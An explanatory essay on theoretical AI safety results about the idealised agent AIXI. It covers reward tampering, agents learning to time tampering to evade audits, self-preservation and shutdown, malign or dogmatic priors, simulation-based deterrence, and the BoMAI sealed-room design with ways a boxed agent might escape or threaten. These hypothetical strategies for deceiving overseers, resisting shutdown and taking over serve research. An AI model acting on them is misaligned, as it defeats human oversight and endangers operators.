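If an unfamiliar machine tampered with its reward, its operators would learn something important about its aims. AIXI's operators already know its aim from the equation. From its tampering, they would learn that AIXI had found a way to control its reward, that it either had not expected punishment or thought the risk worth taking, and that their security had a flaw.

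Goertzel hopes that people would then repair the machine, but AIXI's reasoning would contain no fault to repair. People could instead close the hole, punish the agent or start again.

Punishment meant to teach AIXI not to tamper can also teach it how to avoid getting caught. Suppose it changes the reward file on a Monday, and the operators find the change in Friday's audit and withhold reward for a day. AIXI now has evidence that someone checks the file and that a change made on a Monday can go unnoticed for four days. If it later finds a plan that needs only three days to make its control permanent, it has reason to start on a Monday.

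Like the staged malfunction that Bostrom imagines, a genuine failure could leave the engineers overconfident. They would find a cause, fix it and then see good behaviour, but they would see the same behaviour if AIXI had learned to wait.

AIXI remembers only its history, so if the operators restart it with an empty one, the new agent won't know about the punishment unless its reading includes an account of it. However, the operators will then be selecting for agents that don't get caught. Suppose they try 100 different starting libraries. With 60 of them, AIXI tampers early and openly. With 30, it learns about punishment first and waits, and with 10 it never finds a route to its reward. After the operators discard the 60 that failed, 30 of the remaining 40 libraries produce a waiting agent, so the share has risen from 30 to 75 per cent.

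## Would AIXI protect itself from being switched off or destroyed?

Operators who catch AIXI tampering with its reward can still switch it off. The earlier calculations assumed that AIXI would expect to lose all later reward if this happened, and would try to prevent it. But AIXI's definition places the agent outside its world, where nothing can touch it, so it may not recognize an off switch or a falling weight as a danger. Some people concluded that it would destroy itself long before it could threaten anyone.

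### The anvil problem

Joshua Fox's *Anvil Problem* quotes a 2008 comment in which Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and its computable variant AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity.

In AIXI's equation, every future action is the one with the highest expected reward. No term covers a future in which broken hardware makes AIXI choose a worse action or stop acting. So when AIXI considers dropping an anvil on the computer that runs it, it also plans what it will do after the anvil lands. Fox objects that any real machine would have a body that could be damaged and a program that could change or contain bugs.

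The mistake matters most when AIXI decides whether to experiment. In the earlier example of traps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 tried an action with a 1 per cent chance of success if failure meant losing one cycle's reward, but required a 50 per cent chance if failure was permanent. An AIXI that overlooks its own destruction requires only a 1 per cent chance when it should require 50 per cent.

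Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that more evidence wouldn't help, because everything AIXI has experienced was followed by another percept. A program whose output ends when the anvil lands needs extra instructions for the ending, so AIXI will give more weight to a program whose output continues.

Some participants in online debates found this reassuring. One expected an approximation of AIXI to drop a rock on itself long before it knew enough to be dangerous, and another thought a machine foolish enough to destroy itself would only waste money. A third compared AIXI's limitations to the way the reaction in some nuclear reactors slows as they heat up, which nobody considers a defect.

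### What AIXI can learn about its body

In 2014 several AIXI researchers commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument. One saw no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving a black image with the lowest reward forever, which some of AIXI's programs predict. The researcher said that AIXI might not know dropping the anvil is harmful until it does so, but that the same is true of any learner, including a child. AIXI's teachers could give it very low rewards whenever it approached something dangerous. The researcher thought this might be easier than bringing up a teenager, because AIXI explores no more than is rational.

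Bensinger doubted that such lessons would last. AIXI wouldn't learn from a small, brief penalty near a cliff that the fall is permanent, and it might still suspect a large reward at the bottom. It could also notice that penalties come only when the teacher's hand is near the button, and try going over the cliff once the teacher has gone.

AIXI's knowledge of physics would give it some protection even without lessons. A program that simulates the laboratory predicts that a crushed camera sends no picture and a severed cable carries no reward, so AIXI has reason to protect both. But suppose the camera and the reward cable have their own power supply, and an anvil would hit only the processor. A program that reads AIXI's percepts from the signals in the cables predicts that the percepts will keep coming and that AIXI's actions will still move the robot arm. If AIXI favours that program, it has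 no reason to protect the processor.

Hutter has told Cole Wyeth, his co-author on embedded agents, that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil on itself. Hutter argues that people long believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. Critics reply that people also feel pain, and that those who can't often injure themselves badly. Wyeth answers that engineers can connect damage sensors to the reward, and that AIXI will learn to avoid low rewards long before it knows what they mean.

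Wyeth and Hutter eventually found that they had made different assumptions about what AIXI does after someone interferes with it. Suppose engineers put a harmless electrode into the machine, AIXI's calculation gives "left", and the electrode changes the output to "right". If the history records "right", AIXI sees that the action "right" moved the arm right, and learns nothing about electrodes. It then carries on from there, like someone who takes over a video game after a friend has played a few bad moves.

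In Wyeth's modified version, the agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each step and puts those choices in its history instead. When it sees that it chose "left" and the arm went right, it gives more weight to programs in which electrodes change the arm's movements. From a few harmless experiments, it could infer that an anvil would interfere permanently. Wyeth proved that if a computable rule describes the interference, the modified agent does exactly as well as AIXI would in a world that contained the rule.

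The modification could have a side effect in a physical machine, which could only approximate AIXI. Such a machine might treat its poorer early choices as interference and conclude that more computing power would reduce the interference. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove whether this would happen. If it did, the modification, which is meant to stop the machine from damaging itself, would also give it a reason to acquire more computers.

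### Death as missing probability

Bensinger assumed that AIXI gives almost no weight to the possibility that its percepts will end. However, because of the halting problem, AIXI's hypotheses include programs that never output the next percept, so its probabilities for all possible next percepts can add up to less than one.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. If an environment ν gives probability ν(e) to each possible percept e after some action, the probability of death at that step is

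$$L_\nu = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e)$$

For example, if an action leads to a green light with probability 0.6 and a red light with probability 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that no percept ever arrives again. Without a percept the agent can't take another action, since its policy only gives actions for histories that end in a percept.

Martin and colleagues then compare this with a more familiar model, in which a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. They prove that if the reward in that state is 0, each policy has the same value in both models, because missing percepts and rewards of 0 both add nothing to the expected total. An agent can therefore take death into account without having a concept of it.

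Adding the same number to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent's choices. Here it can, because the value of death stays at 0. Suppose an agent has three steps left and can do good work, do poor work or switch itself off at once. The table shows its rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and then with 1 subtracted from each.

| Choice | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Total | Rewards from −1 to 0 | Total |
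|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Poor work | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Switch off | none | 0 | none | 0 |

Good work earns 0.9 more than poor work on both scales, but switching off is the worst choice on the first scale and the best on the second. Martin and colleagues prove two corresponding results for an agent that already knows its world. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

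If rewards can be positive or negative, whether the agent prefers to be switched off depends on the rewards it expects. With Hutter's chess rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that expects to lose would prefer to be switched off before the last move, while one that expects to win would not.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that engineers could use negative rewards as a safety device. An agent given negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to define in advance what counts as dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. For instance, if the operators switch off any machine that misbehaves, misbehaving may be the quickest way for the agent to get itself shut down.

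### Why survival makes AIXI confident

AIXI has to use its experience to estimate its chance of dying, and that experience includes only steps it survived. Suppose the true world is a program that has a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent at every step, whatever the agent does. Another program gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Each time the agent survives a step, the risky program's weight falls by 10 per cent relative to the safe one's.

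If the risky program is 10 bits shorter, it starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour, but after 66 steps the safe program is more probable. Only about one agent in a thousand lives that long in the risky world, but every agent that does will wrongly favour the safe program. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky program, and the agent can't learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero however risky the true world is.

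This weakens one motive for a takeover. In an earlier example, the operators had a 1 per cent chance of scrapping an obedient agent after each step, which roughly halved the value of obedience. Surviving 1,000 steps would give AIXI evidence of about 23,000 to 1 against such a risk. It would have little reason to take over just to escape it, unless other percepts, such as a report on scrapped machines, supported a program that includes that risk.

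AIXI doesn't become as confident that it would survive actions it avoids. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so the programs in which the jump is fatal keep their share of the weight. AIXI can be sure that it will survive if it behaves as it has so far, and still expect an unfamiliar action to kill it.

### What AIXI could learn from an off switch

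Suppose the operators switch AIXI off every evening and restart it every morning with its history intact. It receives no percepts overnight, so it sees the clock jump from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. It adds up reward over cycles, not hours, so it loses none during the gap and has no reason to resist being switched off.

However, the jumps favour some programs over others. A program that prints a percept every second, whether the machine is on or off, gets the clock wrong each morning, while a program that computes the laboratory and prints a percept only while the machine is running gets it right. If someone scraps the machine in the second program's world, that program will keep computing but never print again. It needs no extra instructions to do this, so Bensinger's argument about program length doesn't count against it.

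The 2016 result implies that AIXI values that ending at 0. If its rewards are positive, it therefore has a reason to stop people from scrapping the machine, even though it does not know that the machine makes its choices. Nobody has proved that AIXI would favour this program in a real laboratory. But operators who often test the off switch may give AIXI the evidence it needs to work out what a permanent switch-off would mean.

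### Agents whose code others can read

Nate Soares, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, described two games that a machine running AIXItl would lose because of what other players can observe about it. In the first, the machine holds cargo worth $1 and a second player holds cargo worth $100. The second player will trade only if it inspects the first eight slots of the machine's memory and finds a simple program that commits the machine to the trade. AIXItl can write only to its output slot, so it never gets the $100 cargo, however long it trains.

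In the second game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate. The machine can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative partner, but working out how takes a long calculation, which heats the machine up. The partner feels the heat and refuses to cooperate with a hot machine, which leaves both players with 1 point. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs at every step and can't stop, so it is always hot and its partner always refuses to cooperate.

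One critic attributed the failure to the machine's wiring and suggested connecting its output to its own memory. Soares replied that a machine that rewrites itself is no longer AIXItl after its first step, so the theorems about AIXItl don't apply to it. Wyeth considers such games very rare in practice, and notes that a patient in a brain scanner couldn't rearrange individual neurons to please a doctor either. He adds that exact AIXI has no code to read, because no program computes it.

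If a physical approximation did have this weakness, its operators could watch its memory, power use or temperature for signs of a harmful plan, and the machine might not know that these signs could reveal its plan. It could still learn from its percepts that the operators tend to arrive just before it carries out certain plans. It couldn't plan without computing, but it could look for something in the room that would keep the operators out.

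### Could AIXI conclude that its actions do nothing?

In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted a stranger failure than self-destruction. He imagined an indestructible box holding a computer that approximates AIXI, with one wire for percepts and another for actions. Two kinds of program predict its percepts equally well. In the first, physics governs everything except the action wire, which carries whatever AIXI chooses. In the second, physics governs everything, including the computer, and the program ignores AIXI's choices. The signals on the action wire still match those choices, because the simulated computer produces them.

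The first kind of program has to specify where AIXI's choices enter the world, which takes 10,000 bits by Christiano's optimistic estimate. The second kind doesn't, so it starts with 2^10,000 times as much weight. But it doesn't affect which action AIXI chooses, because all actions have the same value if none has any effect.

Christiano thought that odd programs of intermediate length would then determine what AIXI does. One such program might ignore AIXI's choices unless it sends a particular string of 19 bits, which would earn a large reward. This program might be only a hundred bits longer than the second kind, so it would far outweigh the first kind. AIXI would send the string, get no reward, and move on to a program that rewards a different string. Its behaviour would look completely erratic.

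Wyeth replied that AIXI's programs are given its actions as input, while a purely physical program has to work them out. No program computes exact AIXI, so a physical program has to store any choice it can't calculate as extra bits, and it loses its advantage after about 10,000 of them. The number of extra bits may stop growing if AIXI settles into a routine that a program can copy, so the reply isn't a proof. Christiano's prediction is more plausible for a computable approximation that can observe its own hardware running.

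Wyeth also expects the programs that ignore AIXI's choices to cancel out, since they add the same amount to the value of every action. Christiano had accepted this for programs that ignore every choice, but he worried about the odd exceptions. A commenter argued that these cancel too, because for each program that rewards a string, another punishes it. The argument holds only if the two programs are equally long and the reward and punishment are equally large, which nobody has shown. The sizes can differ when rewards are limited to between 0 and 1, because an agent that already earns 0.8 can gain at most 0.2 but can lose 0.8.

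### Putting the agent inside its world

A more thorough fix is to include the agent's own actions in its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, "joint AIXI", which uses the universal prior to predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given, but joint AIXI treats them as evidence about which world it is in. Researchers had generally assumed that this agent would fail, but hadn't proved it.

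Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn in almost the simplest world possible, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever it sends, but on some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's confidence in the right answer never settles near 100 per cent. No program can produce such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

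They also prove that the agent does learn this world, and every other deterministic one, if its probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to one. Whether this holds for worlds with randomness is still open. Rescaling removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death. Without rescaling, joint AIXI's remaining doubt is about whether any digit will come back at all, and on the 2016 interpretation this means it keeps giving some probability to dying at the next step.

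Other designs use a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that lets agents reason consistently about agents as powerful as themselves. Ordinary AIXI can't include itself among its hypotheses, because it considers only programs and no program computes it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, but point out that it still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would approach improving itself.

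*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, develops this approach into a general theory. Its agents consider whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. If they have a reflective oracle, their hypotheses include the true universe, so their predictions converge on the truth. Such an agent could consider a universe in which an anvil changes or ends the agent's actions, something Yudkowsky thought AIXI could never do.

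The 2025 theory is mainly about cooperation between agents. It doesn't prove that its agents would protect themselves, but it removes the main theoretical reason to expect that they wouldn't. It also predicts that two identical agents will cooperate even when each would gain by betraying the other, because each takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Operators might therefore be unable to rely on one copy to inform on another.

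### Careless and still dangerous

An AIXI that ignores its own processor still acts to maximize reward, so it still has reason to take control of the reward cable and stop anyone who might cut it. It might strip the laboratory for parts, including the fans that cool its processor, and break down a week later, but people could already have been hurt by then. Even if it accidentally destroyed only itself, that could do harm if it was running a chemical plant at the time.

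Self-destruction protects people only if it happens before a takeover. If each machine had a 1 per cent risk of destroying itself at each step, about 37 per cent would still be intact after 100 steps. If the first good opportunity for a takeover came then, operators who replaced each wrecked machine would need fewer than three machines on average for one to reach it.

They would probably fix the fault first, because they would not want an expensive machine to destroy itself. They could add damage sensors, train it near harmless hazards or use Wyeth's modification. Each of these would make the machine more useful and better at staying in operation without changing what it maximises.

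The operators gain most from AIXI's ignorance if they have a switch that stops only the processor and AIXI hasn't learned that its actions depend on the processor. They could then stop the machine without a struggle, even during a takeover, if they could still reach the switch. AIXI might block their way for another reason, such as the switch being next to the reward cable.

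## Could AIXI's starting beliefs bring the harmful turn forward or prevent it?

AIXI weighs each hypothesis by the length of its shortest program, but that length depends on which universal machine runs the program, and someone has to choose the machine. A difference of a few bits in length can change what AIXI does, as in the earlier example of the reward file.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu imagines an awkward version of the programming language Python that ignores each letter of an instruction unless the programmer types that letter ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to write it in ordinary Python and add a command that runs it, which adds the same length to every program. The added length can be much greater in other languages, and a designer could give one very complicated program a one-letter name.

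A predictor that uses a badly chosen machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, because it may never correct its beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

### A belief AIXI never tests

Leike and Hutter start from any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing the task and leaving the reward cable alone. They define a world that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of worlds while the agent follows this policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which they call going to hell. A "dogmatic prior" gives most of its weight to this world:

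$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ν is the punishing world, ξ is the usual mixture, and ε is a small positive number. The weights, scaled to add up to one, are 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. The new mixture still includes every computable world, so it counts as a universal prior.

With ε at 0.1, the punishing world has a weight of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Suppose the policy earns 0.8 in every cycle, and scale values so that a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1. Obeying is worth 0.8 in either case. Disobeying is worth 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 in the usual mixture, so overall it is worth at most 1/11, or 0.091, and AIXI obeys. As long as AIXI obeys, each percept has the same probability under ν and ξ, so the weights don't change and AIXI faces the same calculation in every cycle.

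Watching other people doesn't help. In the earlier example of the technician's command, AIXI favoured the shorter program, which made no exception for AIXI. On a dogmatic machine, it would favour the program with the exception.

### Obedient for ever, or harmful from the start

A dogmatic prior could keep AIXI obedient for ever, even if it had a robot body, access to the building and a perfect plan. In the earlier example, doing the task was worth 80 and lasting control was worth 100. With the weights above, AIXI values a takeover at only 9.1, even if the takeover is certain to succeed under the usual mixture. A much weaker belief would be enough, because AIXI prefers the task to such a takeover once it gives the punishing world a weight of more than 20 per cent.

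But the theorem covers every computable policy, including one of hitting anyone who comes within reach. AIXI would follow that policy from its first cycle, as long as the policy's expected reward under the usual mixture exceeded ε. It would do so even if it knew nothing about its reward channel and had no prospect of defeating its operators. A dogmatic prior could therefore make AIXI harmful before it had dangerous capabilities, or keep it restrained after it had them.

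Building in obedience this way would have little practical use. The operators would have to write a program that gives the right action after every possible history, and if they had one, they could run it instead of AIXI. They might try a narrower dogma, in which AIXI believes it will be punished only for certain actions, such as moving the robot arm towards the reward cable. AIXI would then have reason to look for a permitted action with the same effect, such as asking a visitor to pull the cable.

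The dogma also does much less to keep AIXI obedient when AIXI has little reward left to lose. Suppose AIXI learns that the operators will scrap it after the next step. Obeying is then worth only 0.8 on the scale where lasting control is worth 100. A takeover attempt with a probability p of success is worth 9.1p, so AIXI makes one if p is above about 9 per cent.

An accident could end it too. If engineers changed AIXI's output with an electrode, as in the earlier example, the history might record an action that broke the dogma. If an ordinary percept followed, AIXI would permanently rule out the punishing world. It would still have the usual mixture and everything it had learned in the meantime, perhaps including a good plan for a takeover. Wyeth sees it as an advantage that people can correct a false belief by giving the agent a suitable history. He also thinks it reasonable for an agent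 to avoid experiments it considers too risky.

A very short horizon weakens the threat. Leike and Hutter describe an agent with a horizon of one cycle as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma favours a policy that is right about every third bit. With a long horizon, AIXI may copy this policy and do worse than random guessing. With a horizon of one cycle, it stops copying the policy as soon as it is confident that the policy's next guess is wrong, because it would earn nothing by obeying.

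### How likely is a bad machine?

The theorem shows that dogmatic machines exist, but not that anyone would pick one by accident. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. With ε at 0.1, a dogmatic machine needs only about four extra bits to run programs written for the original machine. For the original machine to run programs written for the dogmatic one, the translation has to contain the whole favoured policy, so it is long if the policy is complicated.

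They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Every program on the prior's machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions, and the prior weights every way of scrambling them equally. AIXI then expects the same rewards whatever it does, so its behaviour depends entirely on how its designers told it to break ties. This machine is even odder, since its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has cycles.

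There is no agreed definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring short translations to and from some reference machine would rule out elaborate dogmas, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. Some participants in online discussions expected any ordinary programming language to avoid the problem. They had no proof, but they seem likely to be right about elaborate dogmas.

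### Civilisations inside short programs

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign" even if nobody has rigged the machine. The prior favors short programs and ignores how long they run, so it gives a high weight to a short program even if that program simulates a universe for billions of years. Intelligent beings might evolve in that universe.

Xu illustrates this with the Game of Life, in which a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. He estimates that a program would need about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read the output from one cell, though he thinks it could take anywhere from 10 to 1,000 bytes.

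Beings in such a universe might discover that their physics is simple. They could infer that someone elsewhere who predicts with a universal prior gives weight to the program that computes their universe. If they controlled the cell that supplies the program's output, they would control the program's predictions. To keep the predictor from ruling out the program, they would simulate the predictor's world and reproduce its data exactly. When the predictor faced an important decision, they would change the output to serve their own goals.

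A program that changes its behavior partway through usually needs extra bits to specify when. Xu replies that this one doesn't need them, because its inhabitants choose when to make the change and nobody has to write their plan into the program.

The program might also save bits elsewhere. An ordinary program that computes our universe still has to specify which camera, on which planet, supplies the data. The simulated beings narrow this choice by targeting only predictors whose decisions matter to them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If so, concentrating on those cases would save 30 to 40 bits.

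Suppose AIXI has to decide whether to install an unfamiliar program on a thousand factory robots. If the world runs on ordinary physics, installing the program would wreck the factory and end all reward, while refusing would earn AIXI a total reward of 80. If AIXI is in a simulation, installing it would earn full reward forever, worth 100, and refusing would earn nothing. AIXI installs the program if it thinks the probability of the simulation is above about 44 per cent. It would then do harm at a time that suits the simulators, without planning to seize its own reward. This could happen long before AIXI could defeat its operators, because they only have to give it one important decision.

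### Can the simulators reach their target?

One objection is that different civilisations want different things, so their influence should cancel out. Xu answers that a program's weight falls steeply with its length, so the simplest civilisation that cares about a decision may outweigh all the others. Even if 100 civilisations had equal weight, each could act with a 1 per cent chance and otherwise let the others act.

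*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* contains a different objection, in an exchange between Christiano and a critic. Christiano imagines that we discover our own physics is a tiny computer program and spend a billion billion years trying to influence whoever runs it. We can't see which events in our universe produce the program's output, so we try many at once, including unprecedented high-energy experiments, patterns of star-sized clumps of matter and vast numbers of cameras. If there were only a 1 per cent chance that we made the attempt, we would lose about 7 bits of weight.

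The critic replies that intelligence can't help the inhabitants discover a fact that leaves no evidence. Suppose the program has 80 instructions that might each print a 0, a 1 or nothing. The inhabitants could only guess among the 3^80 possibilities, and singling out the right one takes about 127 bits. Christiano answers that the ordinary explanation has the same problem, since hardly any output rule would happen to read one particular camera on Earth. He thinks many more rules would pick up signals that a civilisation had designed for the purpose. Neither has calculated what share of rules would do each.

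*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* relies on a predictor that suspects it is in a simulation. In the paper's example, an oracle advises humans on a war with aliens and works out that the aliens' values are probably more common among simulators than human values. The simulators would control what the oracle sees after it recommends war, and could use this to steer its advice towards the aliens' interests.

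### Wyeth's objections and Wei Dai's reply

In early 2025, Wyeth thought the argument was weak. He called the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. To him, a program that computes Predictoria inside Adversaria seemed to need everything that a program for Predictoria alone needs, plus a description of Adversaria. He also expected different simulators to interfere at different times and in different directions. The longer Predictoria went without interference, the less likely interference would seem. He thought a predictor with limited computation could hardly foresee what a civilisation in a long-running universe would do. Exact AIXI doesn't have that limitation. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also finds that the argument doesn't make sense.

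Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that Adversaria might need no extra description. Suppose the two universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. A program for the real Predictoria contains the laws, the starting conditions and directions for finding the planet. A program for a simulated Predictoria contains the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and directions for finding the simulation. The simulators and their computers arise from the laws, so they take no extra bits. If the two programs are about equally long and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, together these could far outweigh the real planet.

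Dai also thought that a long wait might not reduce this weight. Once the moment for interfering in a simulation had passed, the simulators could stop that simulation and use the computers to run a new one that matched Predictoria's undisturbed history up to that point.

Wyeth changed his mind later in 2025 after conversations with other researchers. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he explains that nothing in the universal prior specifies that its data come from a predictor's sensors. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a dust cloud, so an ordinary program needs extra bits to pick out a robot's camera. The program for Adversaria doesn't need most of those bits, because the simulators care only about decision-makers.

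The result depends on whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe Adversaria. If it saves 10 bits more, the simulation has about a thousand times the weight of the ordinary program, and if it saves 10 bits fewer, about a thousandth. Nobody knows either number of bits. Wyeth disputes that running a trillion simulations gives Adversaria a trillion times the weight of running one. If the shortest description of a simulation is something like "the simulated planet", picking out one of a trillion takes about 40 more bits, which cancels the weight gained by running more of them. If the shortest description is a position in space, running more simulations does give Adversaria more weight.

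Wyeth now considers the argument possible but doubts that the prior is malign in practice. The argument requires Adversaria to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must also care about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. He also expects AIXI to learn eventually that nobody interferes at important moments, though the possibility of interference might affect its behavior for many years.

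Simulators' threats can last longer than their promises. If AIXI does what the simulators want and the promised reward doesn't follow, it drops the programs that predicted the reward. But if it obeys a threat, it never finds out whether the threat was empty, so the threat can work like a dogmatic prior.

### Could people use the same threat?

In 2007 the blogger Rolf Nelson proposed that people could make AIXI behave better by giving it reason to think it might be in a simulation. *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007) uses a story about two engineers and AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI. Alice can build an AI that cares about people, while Bob would build AIXItl by mistake. Nobody knows which engineer is which, and a coin toss decides who builds the machine.

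Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will run a copy of AIXItl, feed it the percepts it would have received if Bob had won, and switch the copy off if it treats people badly. AIXItl receives the same percepts whoever wins, so it can't tell whether it controls the real world or is taking Alice's test.

Nelson values a takeover that ignores people at 1 and one that leaves them reasonable freedom at 0.999. If AIXItl gives the test a probability of p, ignoring people is worth 1 − p, because it earns nothing in the test. Leaving them reasonable freedom is worth 0.999 either way, so AIXItl chooses to do so if p is above 0.1 per cent. The program for the test can therefore be almost 10 bits longer than the program for the real world and still lead AIXItl to leave people their freedom. The two programs might differ mainly in whether they locate the first powerful AI or the second.

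Even if this works, AIXItl still takes over the world, so it isn't benign. Making it give up the takeover requires a much stronger belief. If doing the task earns a reward of 80 and control earns 100, the agent keeps working only when it gives the test a probability above 20 per cent. This means the program for the test must be less than 2 bits longer than the other program.

AIXI is easier to deter in this way than some other hypothetical machines. A machine designed to maximize the number of real paper clips might place no value on simulated ones and so ignore the test. AIXI maximizes the reward on its input channel, which a tester can supply or withhold just as well in a simulation.

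But the plan has demanding requirements. People must have a realistic chance of building the friendly AI, and AIXItl must believe they would do what they announced. The friendly AI must simulate AIXItl's surroundings well enough that AIXItl can't tell the simulation from the real world. AIXItl must also be able to predict the friendly AI. Otherwise it stops considering the test, because it assumes that any world it can't compute will give no reward.

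Nelson lists further problems in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). After building a friendly AI, people might not bother to run the simulations, or might find them too expensive, dangerous or unethical. AIXItl has trouble modelling computers as powerful as itself, which the test would probably require. Other simulation arguments might also outweigh this one, so the civilisations in Christiano's argument could cancel Alice's threat or replace it with demands of their own. In 2007 Nelson thought the chance of success was small but worth pursuing, given the stakes.

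*Message to Any Future AI* builds on Nelson's idea and is meant for a machine to read. It argues that the machine is probably in a simulation that has an unknown number of levels and tests its benevolence. The threat would therefore remain after the machine escaped from one simulation, because it might still be inside another.

While AIXI behaves well, it receives the same percepts in the test as in the real world, so growing stronger doesn't by itself end its restraint. Evidence that the testers couldn't fake might end it. Suppose AIXI starts by thinking the test and the real world equally likely, then sees an experimental result that is ten times as likely in the real world. The probability it assigns to being tested falls to 9 per cent. That is too low to keep it working on its task but, with Nelson's figures, still high enough for it to leave people some freedom after taking over.

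## Does confining the agent to short episodes in a sealed room keep it benign?

A belief that disobedience brings punishment restrains AIXI only while AIXI holds it. An agent that really had nothing to gain from a takeover would be safer, because learning more about the world would only confirm this. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward of its current episode, a session with a fixed number of steps. According to the paper, BoMAI would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient and saw exactly how to take control of its reward. If that is right, an agent could gain dangerous capabilities and still have no reason to use them.

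### The room and the door

BoMAI's computer shares a room with a human operator. At each step BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the computer completes the episode by recording a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and the door unlocks only after that. When an operator returns and starts the next episode, the door locks again.

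BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the episode is over. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.8 a step. After 40 steps, BoMAI finds a way to persuade the operator to leave and build a machine that would take over the laboratory. Even if the plan were certain to succeed, BoMAI would gain nothing from it and would lose the 48 units of reward it could have earned in the remaining 60 steps. A short horizon alone wouldn't remove the incentive to attack. In the earlier examples, it sometimes hastened an attack because the agent could take control before its horizon ended.

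The room makes BoMAI indifferent to the outside world, but indifference doesn't give it a reason to leave that world alone. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, worry that BoMAI might demand high rewards by threatening damage outside, since it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. They answer that BoMAI would need the operator to carry out the damage, knowingly or not. An operator could therefore defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, but would then get no use out of the session.

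All this requires a room that lets no information out. Cohen and his co-authors sketch one in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the equipment erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and note that a person stops only about one every few years. They think a large company could afford to build the room.

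Cohen described an early version of the design in a 2019 online post, now titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and invited criticism. One commenter didn't trust any such box, because a superintelligent machine might understand physics better than the people who built it. Cohen agreed that BoMAI isn't safe if the box leaks, but he thought it very unlikely that an undiscovered way of sending information existed. The agent's capability therefore still matters, because a more knowledgeable agent is more likely to find a leak if there is one.

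### One world-model and a penalty on memory

The room protects people only if BoMAI believes that outside events can't raise its reward, and BoMAI has to learn this. The argument that its rewards are final once the door opens also has a gap, because the computer stores them in memory, where somebody could change them later. BoMAI might suppose that its true reward is the number a certain memory cell will hold a year from now, which would give it a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that changes that number. As with the camera and the slip of paper, this hypothesis fits the past as well as the intended one does, as long as nobody has tampered with anything.

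Two changes to AIXI's way of learning are meant to deal with this. AIXI averages over all the programs that fit its history, whereas BoMAI picks the single most probable world-model at the start of each episode and plans the whole episode as if that model were true. In the earlier example, AIXI tested whether it could tamper with its camera once it saw more than a 5 per cent chance of gaining control that way. BoMAI would ignore a tampering hypothesis with a probability of 40 per cent if another hypothesis had 60, but at 51 per cent it would act as if the tampering hypothesis were certain.

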